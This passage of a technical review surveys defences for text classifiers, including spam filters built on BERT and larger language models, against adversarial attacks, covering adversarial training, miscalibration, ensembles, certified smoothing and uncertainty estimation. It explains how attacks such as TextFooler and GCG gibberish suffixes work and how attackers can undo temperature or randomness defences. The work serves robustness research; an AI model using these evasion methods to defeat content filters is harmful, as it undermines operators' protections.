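Later comparisons have mostly added to this table rather than replaced it. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares twelve defences on BERT and IMDB, and most of its figures for the older ones match those of Li and colleagues. The 19.4% for ASCC quoted earlier is one of the matching figures, so it reflects the 2021 limits on the attacker, not TextFooler's default rules. The paper also reports 84.4% for Text-CRS, a 2024 method, and 90.6% for its own method, growth bounds, both measured under the default rules.

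Comparing results from different set-ups can't show how large the improvement is. For SAFER, a method that votes on altered copies of a text, the 2025 table lists 9.5%, while Li and colleagues measured 39.5% against the same attack. That 30-point difference is larger than most of the gains these papers report.

A 2024 test by Raina, Tan and colleagues, reported in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, was less favourable to the older methods. They trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and ran each attack with the default settings of a standard software library. Accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8% with ordinary training, 19.5% with FreeLB and 15.1% with ASCC. They did not test FreeLB++.

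### Attacks that the training did not include

A defender has to guess what attackers will do, and adversarial training helps less when the guess is wrong. Li and colleagues measured this by giving some defences the attacker's synonym list. On AG News, the ASCC defence had 39.0% accuracy under the TextFooler attack with that list and 28.2% without it. Undefended BERT had 19.1%, so more than half of the gain depended on having the attacker's list. This happened even though the two lists were fairly similar. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

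The loss is greater when the attack is of another kind. Raina and colleagues added examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, to the training data. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%. Under three attacks that replace whole words, the gains were only three to six points:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on DeepWordBug examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 37.4% |
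| PWWS | 20.4% | 26.1% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 22.4% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 34.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that future tests should always hide the attacker's synonyms from the defender, because no one can stop an attacker from using a different list. By that standard, Dong and colleagues' results for ASCC are a best case.

### The price in accuracy and computation

Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on ordinary text. In the 2021 benchmark, methods that shift embeddings raised it slightly, while ASCC lowered it by 2.2 points on AG News and 4.3 on IMDB. Interval bounds lower accuracy the most. In the 2025 comparison, a bidirectional LSTM labelled 74.7% of Yahoo! Answers questions correctly after ordinary training, 70.7% with ASCC and 54.3% with interval bounds.

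Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how much of the incoming text comes from attackers. If that share is q, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × accuracy under attack

On IMDB, ASCC lowers accuracy by 4.3 points on ordinary reviews and raises it by 9.1 points under TextFooler. The loss and gain cancel out when attacks make up 4.3 / (4.3 + 9.1), or about 32%, of the texts. Below that share, the undefended classifier makes fewer mistakes overall. FreeLB++ has no such threshold, since it did better than the undefended classifier on both kinds of text. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which may be wrong for a filter where one missed message does a lot of damage.

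FreeLB++ instead requires much more computation. With 30 steps per update, a training run that used to take an hour would take more than a day. A developer who mainly wants better accuracy on ordinary text can avoid some of this extra time, because that accuracy peaked at five steps.

Training time also varies with the network. Training with interval bounds was very slow on an LSTM but took only five seconds per epoch on a CNN, compared with two seconds for growth bounds.

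### Robustness that is only apparent

A classifier can also score well in these tests because the attack searches badly. When the classifier is extremely confident, each swap hardly changes the probability of the correct class, so the attack can't use that probability to find the swaps that lead towards an error. Raina and colleagues found that this effect alone can triple accuracy under attack.

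They produced it with a single number, the temperature T, which divides every score before the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When the temperature T is 1, this is the ordinary formula. A temperature below 1 makes the classifier more confident, and one above 1 makes it less confident. Dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the predicted classes stay the same.

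The message from the start of the report scores 2.0 for spam and 0.5 for not spam, so spam leads by 1.5. Suppose one wording change cuts the lead to 1.0 and a second cuts it to −0.1, which flips the prediction. At T = 1, the spam probability falls from 81.8% to 73.1% and then to 47.5%, so the attacker can see that the first change helped.

At T = 0.05, the leads become 30, 20 and −2. The first two probabilities fall short of 1 by about 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻⁹, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1. The first change therefore appears to have no effect, and an attack that keeps only changes that visibly lower the spam probability will discard it. But the two changes together still fool the classifier, lowering the spam probability to 12%.

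Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa by lowering the undefended model's temperature without further training. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the model's prediction for every possible text stayed the same.

An attacker who has the classifier's scores and a set of labelled texts can undo the trick by picking the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable on average. In the example above, the classifier's scores after division are 40 and 10, and dividing them by 20 restores the original 2.0 and 0.5. The attacker runs the attack on a copy of the classifier rescaled this way, then submits the resulting texts to the real classifier. With this method, accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.8%.

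The same thing can happen to a developer by accident. One adversarial training method borrowed from image classification, DDi-AT, seemed to work very well on text until Raina and colleagues applied this correction. They traced the effect to a step that rescales gradients to a standard length during training, which drove the model's confidence to nearly 100%. A likely reason is that updates then no longer shrink as the loss approaches zero. Adding this step to other kinds of training had the same effect:

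| DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes | Ordinary accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, temperature corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, temperature lowered afterwards | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| ASCC with rescaled gradients | 87.8% | 54.3% | 15.1% |

If a paper reported only the middle column, ASCC with rescaled gradients would appear to triple robustness, but with the temperature corrected, it did worse than no defence. Raina and colleagues saw the same general pattern with BERT and RoBERTa and on two other datasets.

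Very low confidence also hampers attacks, though less. When the probabilities of both classes were pushed to almost exactly 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Choosing the temperature from labelled texts barely helped the attacker here, but running an attack at a series of temperatures and keeping the one at which it succeeded most often brought accuracy back down to 22.0%. This second procedure is slower and sends many similar queries, which the operator of an online service might notice.

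Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness test include at least the simple temperature correction. Applying it to the 90.6% reported for growth bounds would be useful, because a penalty on slopes could also flatten the changes in probability that TextFooler relies on. Extreme confidence offers no real protection in practice, since the label-only attacks described by Guo and colleagues don't use probabilities and should work equally well at any temperature.

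Training at a high temperature can also produce a smaller gain that remains after the correction. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa with T = 200, which brings the probabilities closer together, so the network has to learn scores that are further apart. Compared with the same training at T = 1, corrected accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. The DeepWordBug result was nearly as high as with training on that attack's own examples. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by one point.

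Why this works is unclear. Raina and colleagues suggest that widely spaced scores put each text further from the boundary between classes, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work. Training must also change the network in some other way, because the correction would cancel a change that only multiplied all the scores by a constant.

### Larger language models as classifiers

BERT has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and newer language models have billions. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether larger models are more robust to attack. They turned two families of open models into classifiers: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six tasks included detecting spam, classifying the sentiment of IMDB reviews and judging which of two chatbot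 replies is less harmful.

Their attacks add a short string, usually nonsense, to the end of the text and leave the rest unchanged. The main one, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens in the string, keeps the best one and repeats. The attacker needs a copy of the model. The success of such an attack is little evidence that replacing words with synonyms would also work, but the attack is a realistic threat to a spam filter, since a spammer can easily put gibberish at the bottom of a message.

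Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of identifying the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

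Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate dropped from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and to below 5% with further rounds. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round required more.

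Adversarial training used little computation compared with building a language model. For Pythia on spam classification, adversarial training with 0.001% of the computation used in the model's original training cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. The extra computation is therefore a weaker objection for anyone who already has a large model, but it still matters for a team that attacks and retrains its model regularly.

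Attackers can also use more computation. Longer searches steadily raised the success rate against both defended and undefended models, and the defence did not become secure at any level. Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to keep a 2% success rate.

On a chart with logarithmic axes, this relationship is a line with a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The line shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues. That is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and attack still required less compute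 than defence for every model in the experiment.

Howe and colleagues also tested attacks that the training had not included. Models of every size trained against GCG resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds 25 tokens and doesn't use gradients. When GCG inserted its string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When it inserted the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. They ran this test only once per model because it took so much compute, but the failure was consistent across sizes.

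### Why shortcuts can survive

These tests all measure whether a prediction stays correct when the wording changes. The newsgroup classifier described by Ribeiro and colleagues had a different fault. It recognised atheism by header words such as "Posting". Adversarial training does not directly target this fault. It trains a classifier to keep the right label under every permitted rewording, and a classifier can do that while relying on irrelevant words, as long as those words still indicate the label after the permitted changes.

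Adversarial training is especially likely to leave a classifier relying on a shortcut word that has no listed synonyms, such as a name, because the simulated attacker can't replace it. Suppose a film-review classifier adds up a contribution from each word. "Superb" adds 2.0 to the lead of "favourable", and a director's name adds 1.0, only because most reviews of that director's films in the training data were favourable. The lead is therefore 3.0. The attacker can replace "superb" with "fine", which adds just 0.5, but can't replace the name, so the lead falls to 1.5.

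The training objective is now to raise this worst-case lead. Doubling the weight of the director's name raises it by 1.0, while doubling the weights of "superb" and "fine" raises it by only 0.5. So adversarial training may push the classifier towards the shortcut. It could also raise the lead in the intended way, by teaching the classifier to treat "fine" like "superb", but the objective does not favour this over the shortcut.

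A shortcut can also survive when the word it relies on has synonyms. If an attacker may replace "Posting" with "mailing", the classifier can meet the training objective by treating both words as signs of atheism. Adversarial training works against a shortcut only when a permitted change breaks the pattern behind it. For example, if reviewers who liked a film tended to write "flick" and others wrote "movie", swapping the two words would make the pattern useless, and the classifier would have to find a better one.

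This argument follows from the training objective, but the experiments above don't test it. Li, Raina, Howe and their colleagues all measured accuracy on texts from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut still works. A direct test would be to repeat the newsgroup experiment with adversarial training and check whether accuracy on web pages rises above 57%.

The failure against strings at the beginning of a text suggests that adversarial training can itself teach narrow rules. A model whose training attacks all came at the end of a message could reduce its loss by giving less weight to the end, without getting better at recognising spam. Howe and colleagues did not examine which words their models relied on, so this is one of several possible explanations.

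## Ensembles of models and of altered copies of a text

An ensemble combines several predictions for each text, whereas a classifier defended by adversarial training still makes only one. The predictions come either from several models given the same text or from a single model given many altered copies of it. In both designs, the hope is that a change of wording that makes one prediction wrong will not make most of the others wrong.

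### Several models reading one text

The members of an ensemble are often networks of the same type, trained separately from different random starting values. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. Averaging their probabilities instead gives confident members more influence. If three models put the probability of spam at 95%, 45% and 40%, a majority vote predicts not spam, but the average is 60%, so averaging predicts spam. Disagreement between members can also be used to measure uncertainty. The trust check also uses a vote, among word-embedding models.

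How much a majority vote helps depends on whether the models make their mistakes on the same texts. If three models are each wrong on 20% of texts in a two-class task and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.8%, and the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%. The majority is then wrong on 10.4% of texts, about half the error rate of a single model. If all three are wrong on the same texts, the majority is wrong on 20%, the same as a single model. A vote can also be less accurate than a single model. The three models make 60 errors in total on 100 texts, and if exactly two models are wrong whenever any model is, the majority is wrong on 30 texts.

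Ensemble members rarely make independent errors on ordinary text, because they are trained on the same data and the same texts tend to be hard for all of them. An attacker makes shared errors more common by searching for texts that the members misclassify together. Even an attack aimed at one member can defeat the vote if it transfers, meaning that the altered text also fools other models. Suppose three models vote, and a text that fools model A also fools B and C with probability t each, independently. The majority is wrong unless both B and C classify the text correctly, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − t)². That is 36% when t is 20%, and 84% when t is 60%.

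*SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) compared an ensemble of five recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, with a single one on film reviews, hate speech and clickbait headlines. On ordinary texts, the ensemble raised the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.86 to 0.89. Under three attacks, average accuracy was 24% for the ensemble and 27% for the single network. The networks' mistakes on ordinary texts evidently differed enough for averaging to remove some of them, but the attacks still produced wordings that fooled the ensemble.

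Results for other networks were less uniform. An ensemble of CNNs raised accuracy on clickbait under the PWWS attack from 57% to 78%. Le and colleagues also tried two methods from image classification that train ensemble members to differ. One, which makes the members rely on different features of the input, raised average accuracy under attack from 27% to 36% for the recurrent networks and from about 24% to 37% for the CNNs. The other, which makes them disagree about the less likely classes, reached only 28% for the recurrent networks and 21% for the CNNs. The researchers had too little graphics memory to train several BERTs together, so the comparison doesn't show how an ensemble of larger models would perform.

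### Attacks on the whole ensemble

A word-substitution attack needs no changes to work on an ensemble. If the service returns the combined probability, the attacker keeps each swap that lowers it, just as with a single model. An attacker who has copies of all the members can average their gradients, which takes one backward pass per member.

Combining different defences does not necessarily prevent this. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined three combinations for image classifiers. Two used components designed to work together, and the third joined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker defeated all three with small changes to the images.

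Larger and more varied combinations might do better. *ATHENA* (2020) trains each member on images transformed in a different way and then combines the predictions, for example by majority vote. According to the paper, two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every attacker, but members complement each other as their number and variety grow. Both works concern images, so they are indirect evidence about text. Still, the result of He and colleagues is a good reason to distrust any ensemble whose designers tested attacks only on its individual members.

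### Expert heads that change with the text

SHIELD, the defence that Le and colleagues propose, tries to make the attacker's search unreliable. It keeps a trained network and replaces only the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a text into class scores. Five small networks, called heads, take its place. Training chooses between one and three hidden layers for each head and pushes the heads to respond to different words, by making their gradients with respect to the word embeddings differ. The final scores are

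ŷ = (1/5) Σⱼ αⱼ wⱼ ỹⱼ

Here ỹⱼ is the list of class scores from head j, and wⱼ is a weight that depends on the text. The number αⱼ is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each prediction and tends to be larger for heads with a larger wⱼ.

Each word swap in a substitution attack also changes SHIELD's mixture of heads. The probability of the correct class may fall only because of this change, so the attacker may keep a swap that does little to cause an error.

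Le and colleagues tested SHIELD on four networks and three datasets with 14 attacks that did not use the model's gradients. SHIELD improved accuracy under attack in 154 of the 168 combinations. Averaged over TextFooler, DeepWordBug and PWWS, BERT's accuracy rose from 31% to 58%, compared with 45% for adversarial training on shifted embeddings. The gain varied greatly by task. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 49% to 92% on clickbait but only from 9% to 26% on film reviews. SHIELD adds about 8% to BERT's parameters, while an ensemble of five BERTs would add 400%.

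However, none of the 14 attacks was adaptive, and Le and colleagues tuned the amount of randomness against TextFooler and DeepWordBug on separate texts. Like the extreme confidence that Raina and colleagues studied, SHIELD may make errors harder to find without removing them. An attacker could send each candidate text several times and average the results, which would cancel most of the random variation and leave an ordinary classifier whose output depends only on the text. Le and colleagues argue that repeated queries reveal nothing new because the same text always gets the same weights w, but averaging should work for the same reason.

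### Random mixtures of synonyms

A single model has to classify altered copies of the text to produce several predictions. This technique, called randomised smoothing, also came from image classification. An adversarial text usually depends on a particular combination of words, so further random changes often break that combination and restore the correct prediction.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) replaces each word's embedding with a random mixture of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. The mixture is a point in the same convex hull that ASCC searches. Its weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to 1. The distribution's settings determine whether a typical mixture is close to a single word or to an even blend.

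The training region also includes synonyms of synonyms, because if an attacker has already replaced "good" with "decent", the random copies will contain neighbours of "decent", some of which are not neighbours of "good". Training uses gradient steps to find harmful mixtures in this larger region, and includes every mixture found along the way.

To classify a text, the method makes 16 random copies and averages their probabilities, with more weight on confident predictions. For two classes, the weight of a copy is

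w = (p₁ − p₂)ʳ

where p₁ is the higher probability, p₂ is the lower one, and r is a setting tuned beforehand. If three copies give the spam probabilities from the earlier example (95%, 45% and 40%) and r = 1, their weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The weighted average is 82%, compared with 60% for the plain average.

On IMDB, this raised an LSTM's accuracy under GeneticAttack from 0.0% to 77.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 89.8% to 88.2%. On AG News, accuracy under the same attack rose from 9.8% to 89.5%. These results are a best case because the defender took synonyms from the same list that GeneticAttack uses.

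The vote accounts for a small part of the gain. Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler version, which swaps every word for a random synonym in training and prediction and then combines the predictions. It reached only 8.1% on IMDB. They also removed parts of the full method one at a time, starting from a version with 75.4% accuracy under GeneticAttack:

| Version | Accuracy under GeneticAttack |
|---|---|
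| Full method | 75.4% |
| One copy instead of 16 | 66.0% |
| No search for harmful mixtures in training | 40.8% |
| No synonyms of synonyms in training | 30.4% |

Most of the protection therefore comes from what is really adversarial training, and the method offers no certificate.

### A certificate from counted votes

*SAFER* uses randomly altered copies of a text to prove that a prediction will hold. It replaces each word independently with one drawn uniformly at random from a set of up to 100 related words. The classifier labels 5,000 such copies, with each label counting as one vote. Training uses similar copies so that the classifier can handle them.

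The proof depends on how much the replacement sets of two synonyms overlap. Suppose "great" and "grand" each have 100 possible replacements and share 90 of them. If an attacker changes "great" to "grand", 90% of the random copies are still drawn from the shared words, exactly as before. Only the remaining 10% can vote differently, so no class can gain or lose more than 10 percentage points. For a whole text, let oᵢ be the smallest overlap between word i and any of its synonyms. The most that any vote share can change is

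q = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_L

In the worst case the leading class loses q and the runner-up gains q. With p₁ and p₂ as their shares of the vote, the prediction is certain to hold if

p₁ − p₂ − 2q > 0

Take an invented review with two replaceable words, whose overlaps are 0.90 and 0.95. Then q = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145. If the vote is 80% favourable and 20% unfavourable, the condition gives

0.80 − 0.20 − 0.29 = 0.31

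This is above zero, so the certificate holds. Even the worst permitted rewording leaves "favourable" with 65.5% of the vote. If the vote is 60% to 40%, the result is

0.60 − 0.40 − 0.29 = −0.09

and the certificate fails. A rewording might reduce "favourable" to 45.5%, although the calculation doesn't show that such a rewording exists.

The true vote shares are unknown because the 5,000 copies are only a sample of all possible copies, so *SAFER* subtracts a margin. For two classes and a 1% risk of a false certificate, the margin is 0.046. The 80% vote passes with 0.26 to spare.

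This formula makes long texts hard to certify. With 100 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, q is 0.63, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. *SAFER* addresses this by joining all words that a chain of synonyms connects into one group. If a group has no more than 100 words, every word in it uses the whole group as its replacement set. The overlap is then exactly 1, and swapping one member for another makes no difference to the random copies. Words in larger groups get only their 100 nearest neighbours.

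Raising the limit of 100 makes more groups complete but moves the copies further from the original text. With a CNN on IMDB, the results were:

| Largest replacement set | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate. Interval bounds reached 79.7% in the same test. *SAFER* also worked with BERT, which was the larger advance in 2020. With BERT, it certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews even if an attacker could replace every word. On Amazon product reviews with five classes, *SAFER* with a CNN certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds.

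These guarantees hold only if the attacker takes substitutes only from the defender's synonym table. TextFooler uses its own, so SAFER's low accuracy under that attack doesn't contradict the proof.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, present RanMASK, a method that needs no synonym list. It makes many copies of a text, replaces a fixed share of the words in each with blank markers, and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for the copies. BERT and related models were trained partly to predict hidden words, so they can often classify the copies correctly despite the gaps.

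In one example, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". Five copies of the altered sentence each have two words hidden. The classifier labels three copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the final label is positive. Real predictions use 1,000 copies, and certificates use 5,000.

A changed word can't affect a copy in which it is hidden. If a text has h words, the attacker changes d of them, and k words stay visible, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

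Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a 40-word news item with 90% of its words hidden, k is 4. If the attacker changes five words, Δ is 0.43. The correct class can then lose at most 43 percentage points, so it keeps a majority if it started with more than 93% of the vote. With only half of the words hidden, Δ is 0.98, and no vote is large enough.

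Zeng and colleagues loosen this condition to

p − βΔ > 0.5

where p is the correct class's share of the vote. β is its share among copies of the original text in which at least one of the attacked positions is visible, since only those votes can be lost. To estimate β, they chose the attacked positions at random and found that the result was very close to p, so they use p in its place. In the news example, a vote of 90% then passes (0.90 − 0.90 × 0.43 = 0.51), while with β = 1 it would fail (0.90 − 0.43 = 0.47).

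An attacker doesn't choose positions at random, though. If a review is favourable only because of the word "love", copies that show "love" will vote correctly more often than the average copy. This makes β for that position higher than p, so the attack can remove more correct votes than the formula allows. Certificates calculated with β = p are therefore estimates. The stricter version with β = 1 avoids this problem.

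Zeng and colleagues calculated that they had certified more than half of the AG News texts against any change to five words, using RoBERTa with 90% of the words hidden. Ordinary accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 95.7% when half the words were hidden. Sentiment was harder to certify, and on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the best result was certification against changes to two words, with 70% hidden and accuracy at 83.3%. With 90% hidden, accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing, because most copies hid the few words that express an opinion.

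They also attacked RanMASK on AG News, using 100 copies per prediction to save time. The table includes results for both ways of combining the copies. The ordinary accuracy figures come from the TextFooler test.

| RoBERTa on AG News | Ordinary accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.9% | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.9% | 24.6% | 28.3% | 44.0% |
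| RanMASK, averaged scores | 89.1% | 42.7% | 30.0% | 45.4% |
| RanMASK, counted votes | 91.2% | 55.1% | 41.1% | 57.5% |

Counting votes beat averaging scores by 11 to 12 points under each attack. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of RanMASK's success to vote counting, because it can mislead an attack that searches one swap at a time. A swap may lower a copy's score for the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing its vote, so the attacker sees no progress. About 12 of the 39 points that RanMASK gained under TextFooler may therefore disappear against an attacker with a better search.

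### Insertions, deletions and reordering

An attacker can also add, remove or move words. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends the certificates to these changes by matching the random alteration to the expected attack. For substitutions, it draws close synonyms more often than distant ones. It shuffles words to counter reordering, blanks out words to counter deletion, and adds random noise to the embeddings to counter insertion. The alterations for deletion and insertion also include shuffling, because removing or adding a word shifts the words after it.

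The table gives certified accuracy for BERT with the mildest alterations, on 500 texts from each dataset. The Amazon reviews here have two classes.

| Dataset | SAFER, substitution | Text-CRS, substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

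Each certificate covers changes up to a calculated size, which differs from text to text, so these percentages don't show how much rewriting the classifier can withstand. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Text-CRS beats both SAFER and CISS, a 2022 method, with two exceptions, although they say it does so in every setting. The larger exception is on IMDB with the strongest alterations, where CISS certified 84.0% and Text-CRS 78.8%.

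They also tested texts that five attacks had altered to fool an undefended classifier. On average, Text-CRS labelled 81.7% of these correctly and with a certificate, so most of the attacks did not transfer to it. This result is encouraging for cases where an attacker can practise only on an undefended model, but it is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who can query Text-CRS itself.

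Later variants have improved on RanMASK in some settings. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random words instead of hiding them and certifies against a limited number of edits, including insertions and deletions. On four of five datasets, it had higher ordinary accuracy than RanMASK and its certificates covered more altered texts. On AG News, whose texts are short, RanMASK did better when more than 90% of the words were hidden. *MaskPure* (2024) replaces the hidden words with new ones before the classifier votes. At best, it certified half of the AG News texts against two changed words. RanMASK matched this when it hid the same share of words and reached five changed words when it hid more, although the comparison is not entirely fair, according to the paper.

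### The cost of many predictions

All of this voting happens when the classifier is in use. Five separate models cost five times as much to run as one. For altered copies, the cost depends on the method:

| Method | Copies for a prediction | Copies for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 16 | No certificate |
| RanMASK | 1,000 (100 in attack tests) | 5,000 |
| SAFER | Any number; more copies give a steadier vote | 5,000 |
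| Text-CRS | 100 to choose the class | 100,000 more |

Suppose a mail server receives 100,000 messages a day and the classifier takes 5 milliseconds per copy. With 100 copies per message, one machine needs about 14 hours to classify a day's mail. With 1,000 copies, it needs nearly six days, so the operator would need six machines to keep up. A Text-CRS certificate would take more than eight minutes per message. The operator could save time by processing copies in parallel, and could estimate the filter's robustness by calculating certificates for only a sample of messages.

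Using more copies reduces the random variation in the vote, but it does not make up for a badly trained classifier, because every vote comes from the same model. If that model has learned to treat a director's name as a sign of a good film, it can make the same mistake on thousands of copies.

Researchers have since applied randomly altered copies to other systems. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents in search results. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words, replaces them with words of similar meaning and takes the most frequent answer from a large language model. The added computation matters more with a large language model, because a vote over 100 copies requires 100 calls to a model that may have a hundred times as many parameters as BERT.

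## Measuring a classifier's uncertainty with dropout, ensembles and Bayesian methods

The voting methods above combine many predictions into one label. How much those predictions disagree can also help an operator judge how far to trust the label. A mail filter could then sort the messages on which the predictions mostly agree and leave the rest to a person. The confidence that every classifier already produces is the measure of certainty that takes the least computation.

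### Calibration and temperature scaling

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far confidence departs from the actual share of correct predictions. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of texts in bin i, and n is the total number of texts. Suppose 600 of 1,000 texts fall in a bin with 95% average confidence and 88% accuracy, and the other 400 fall in a bin with 70% average confidence and 66% accuracy. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.058, so confidence differs from accuracy by about six percentage points on average.

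*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. Temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest remedy it tested, and often the most effective. The developer fits the temperature T on labelled held-out texts, as the attacker in Raina and colleagues' tests did to undo extreme confidence. With T = 2, the 82% spam probability in this report's first example becomes 68%.

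*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier evidence that accuracy and calibration get worse when new data differ from the training data. A temperature fitted on last year's mail may therefore be wrong for this year's mail.

### Why a calibrated score can still rank errors badly

A classifier can have a low ECE even when its confidence does not separate right predictions from wrong ones. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that a classifier can reach an ECE of zero by ignoring the text and giving every input the same probabilities, as long as those match the class frequencies.

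Two hypothetical spam filters are each right on 900 of 1,000 messages. Filter A gives every prediction 90% confidence. Filter B gives 800 predictions 99% confidence and is right on 99% of them, and gives the other 200 predictions 54% confidence and is right on 54%. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But a person who can check only 200 messages would find 92 of filter B's 100 errors by checking the ones with 54% confidence. Filter A's confidence is the same for every message, so the person would have to choose 200 at random and would find about 20 errors.

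The average loss does distinguish the two filters, at 0.33 for filter A and 0.18 for filter B, so Heiss and colleagues use it as their main measure.

Temperature scaling cannot turn filter A into filter B. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, and dividing every gap by the same number leaves the texts in the same order. With three or more classes, the order can change a little. A text with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% initially ranks above one with 48%, 26% and 26%, but at T = 0.5 their top probabilities become 51% and 63%. This hardly matters in practice. When Heiss and colleagues applied temperature scaling to ensembles on six text datasets, the quality of the ranking stayed practically the same, so improving it requires information that a single set of scores doesn't contain.

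### Averaging over possible models

Uncertainty in a classifier's prediction can come from the data or the model. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, arises when the text itself is ambiguous, as in a review that praises the acting and condemns the plot. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, arises when the training data don't determine which model is right. More training data should reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues compare data uncertainty to a group of doctors who all say the symptoms are inconclusive, and model uncertainty to a group in which each doctor is sure of a different diagnosis.

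Bayesian methods express model uncertainty as a probability distribution over the network's parameters, θ. The distribution p(θ | D), called the posterior, gives more weight to parameter values that fit the training data D and agree with assumptions made beforehand. The prediction is an average over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

If the parameters had only two possible settings, with posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%, and these gave a message spam probabilities of 90% and 20%, the average would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. A real network has far too many possible settings for an exact calculation, so the sum on the right replaces the integral with M settings drawn from the posterior. The practical methods differ mainly in how they obtain those settings. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, sorts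 them into five families: Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, cheaper approximations of ensembles, and methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain or need only one pass.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each update, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on:

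1. Switch off a random set of units and classify the text.
2. Repeat with a new random set, for T passes in total.
3. Average the probabilities to get the prediction, and measure how much they vary.

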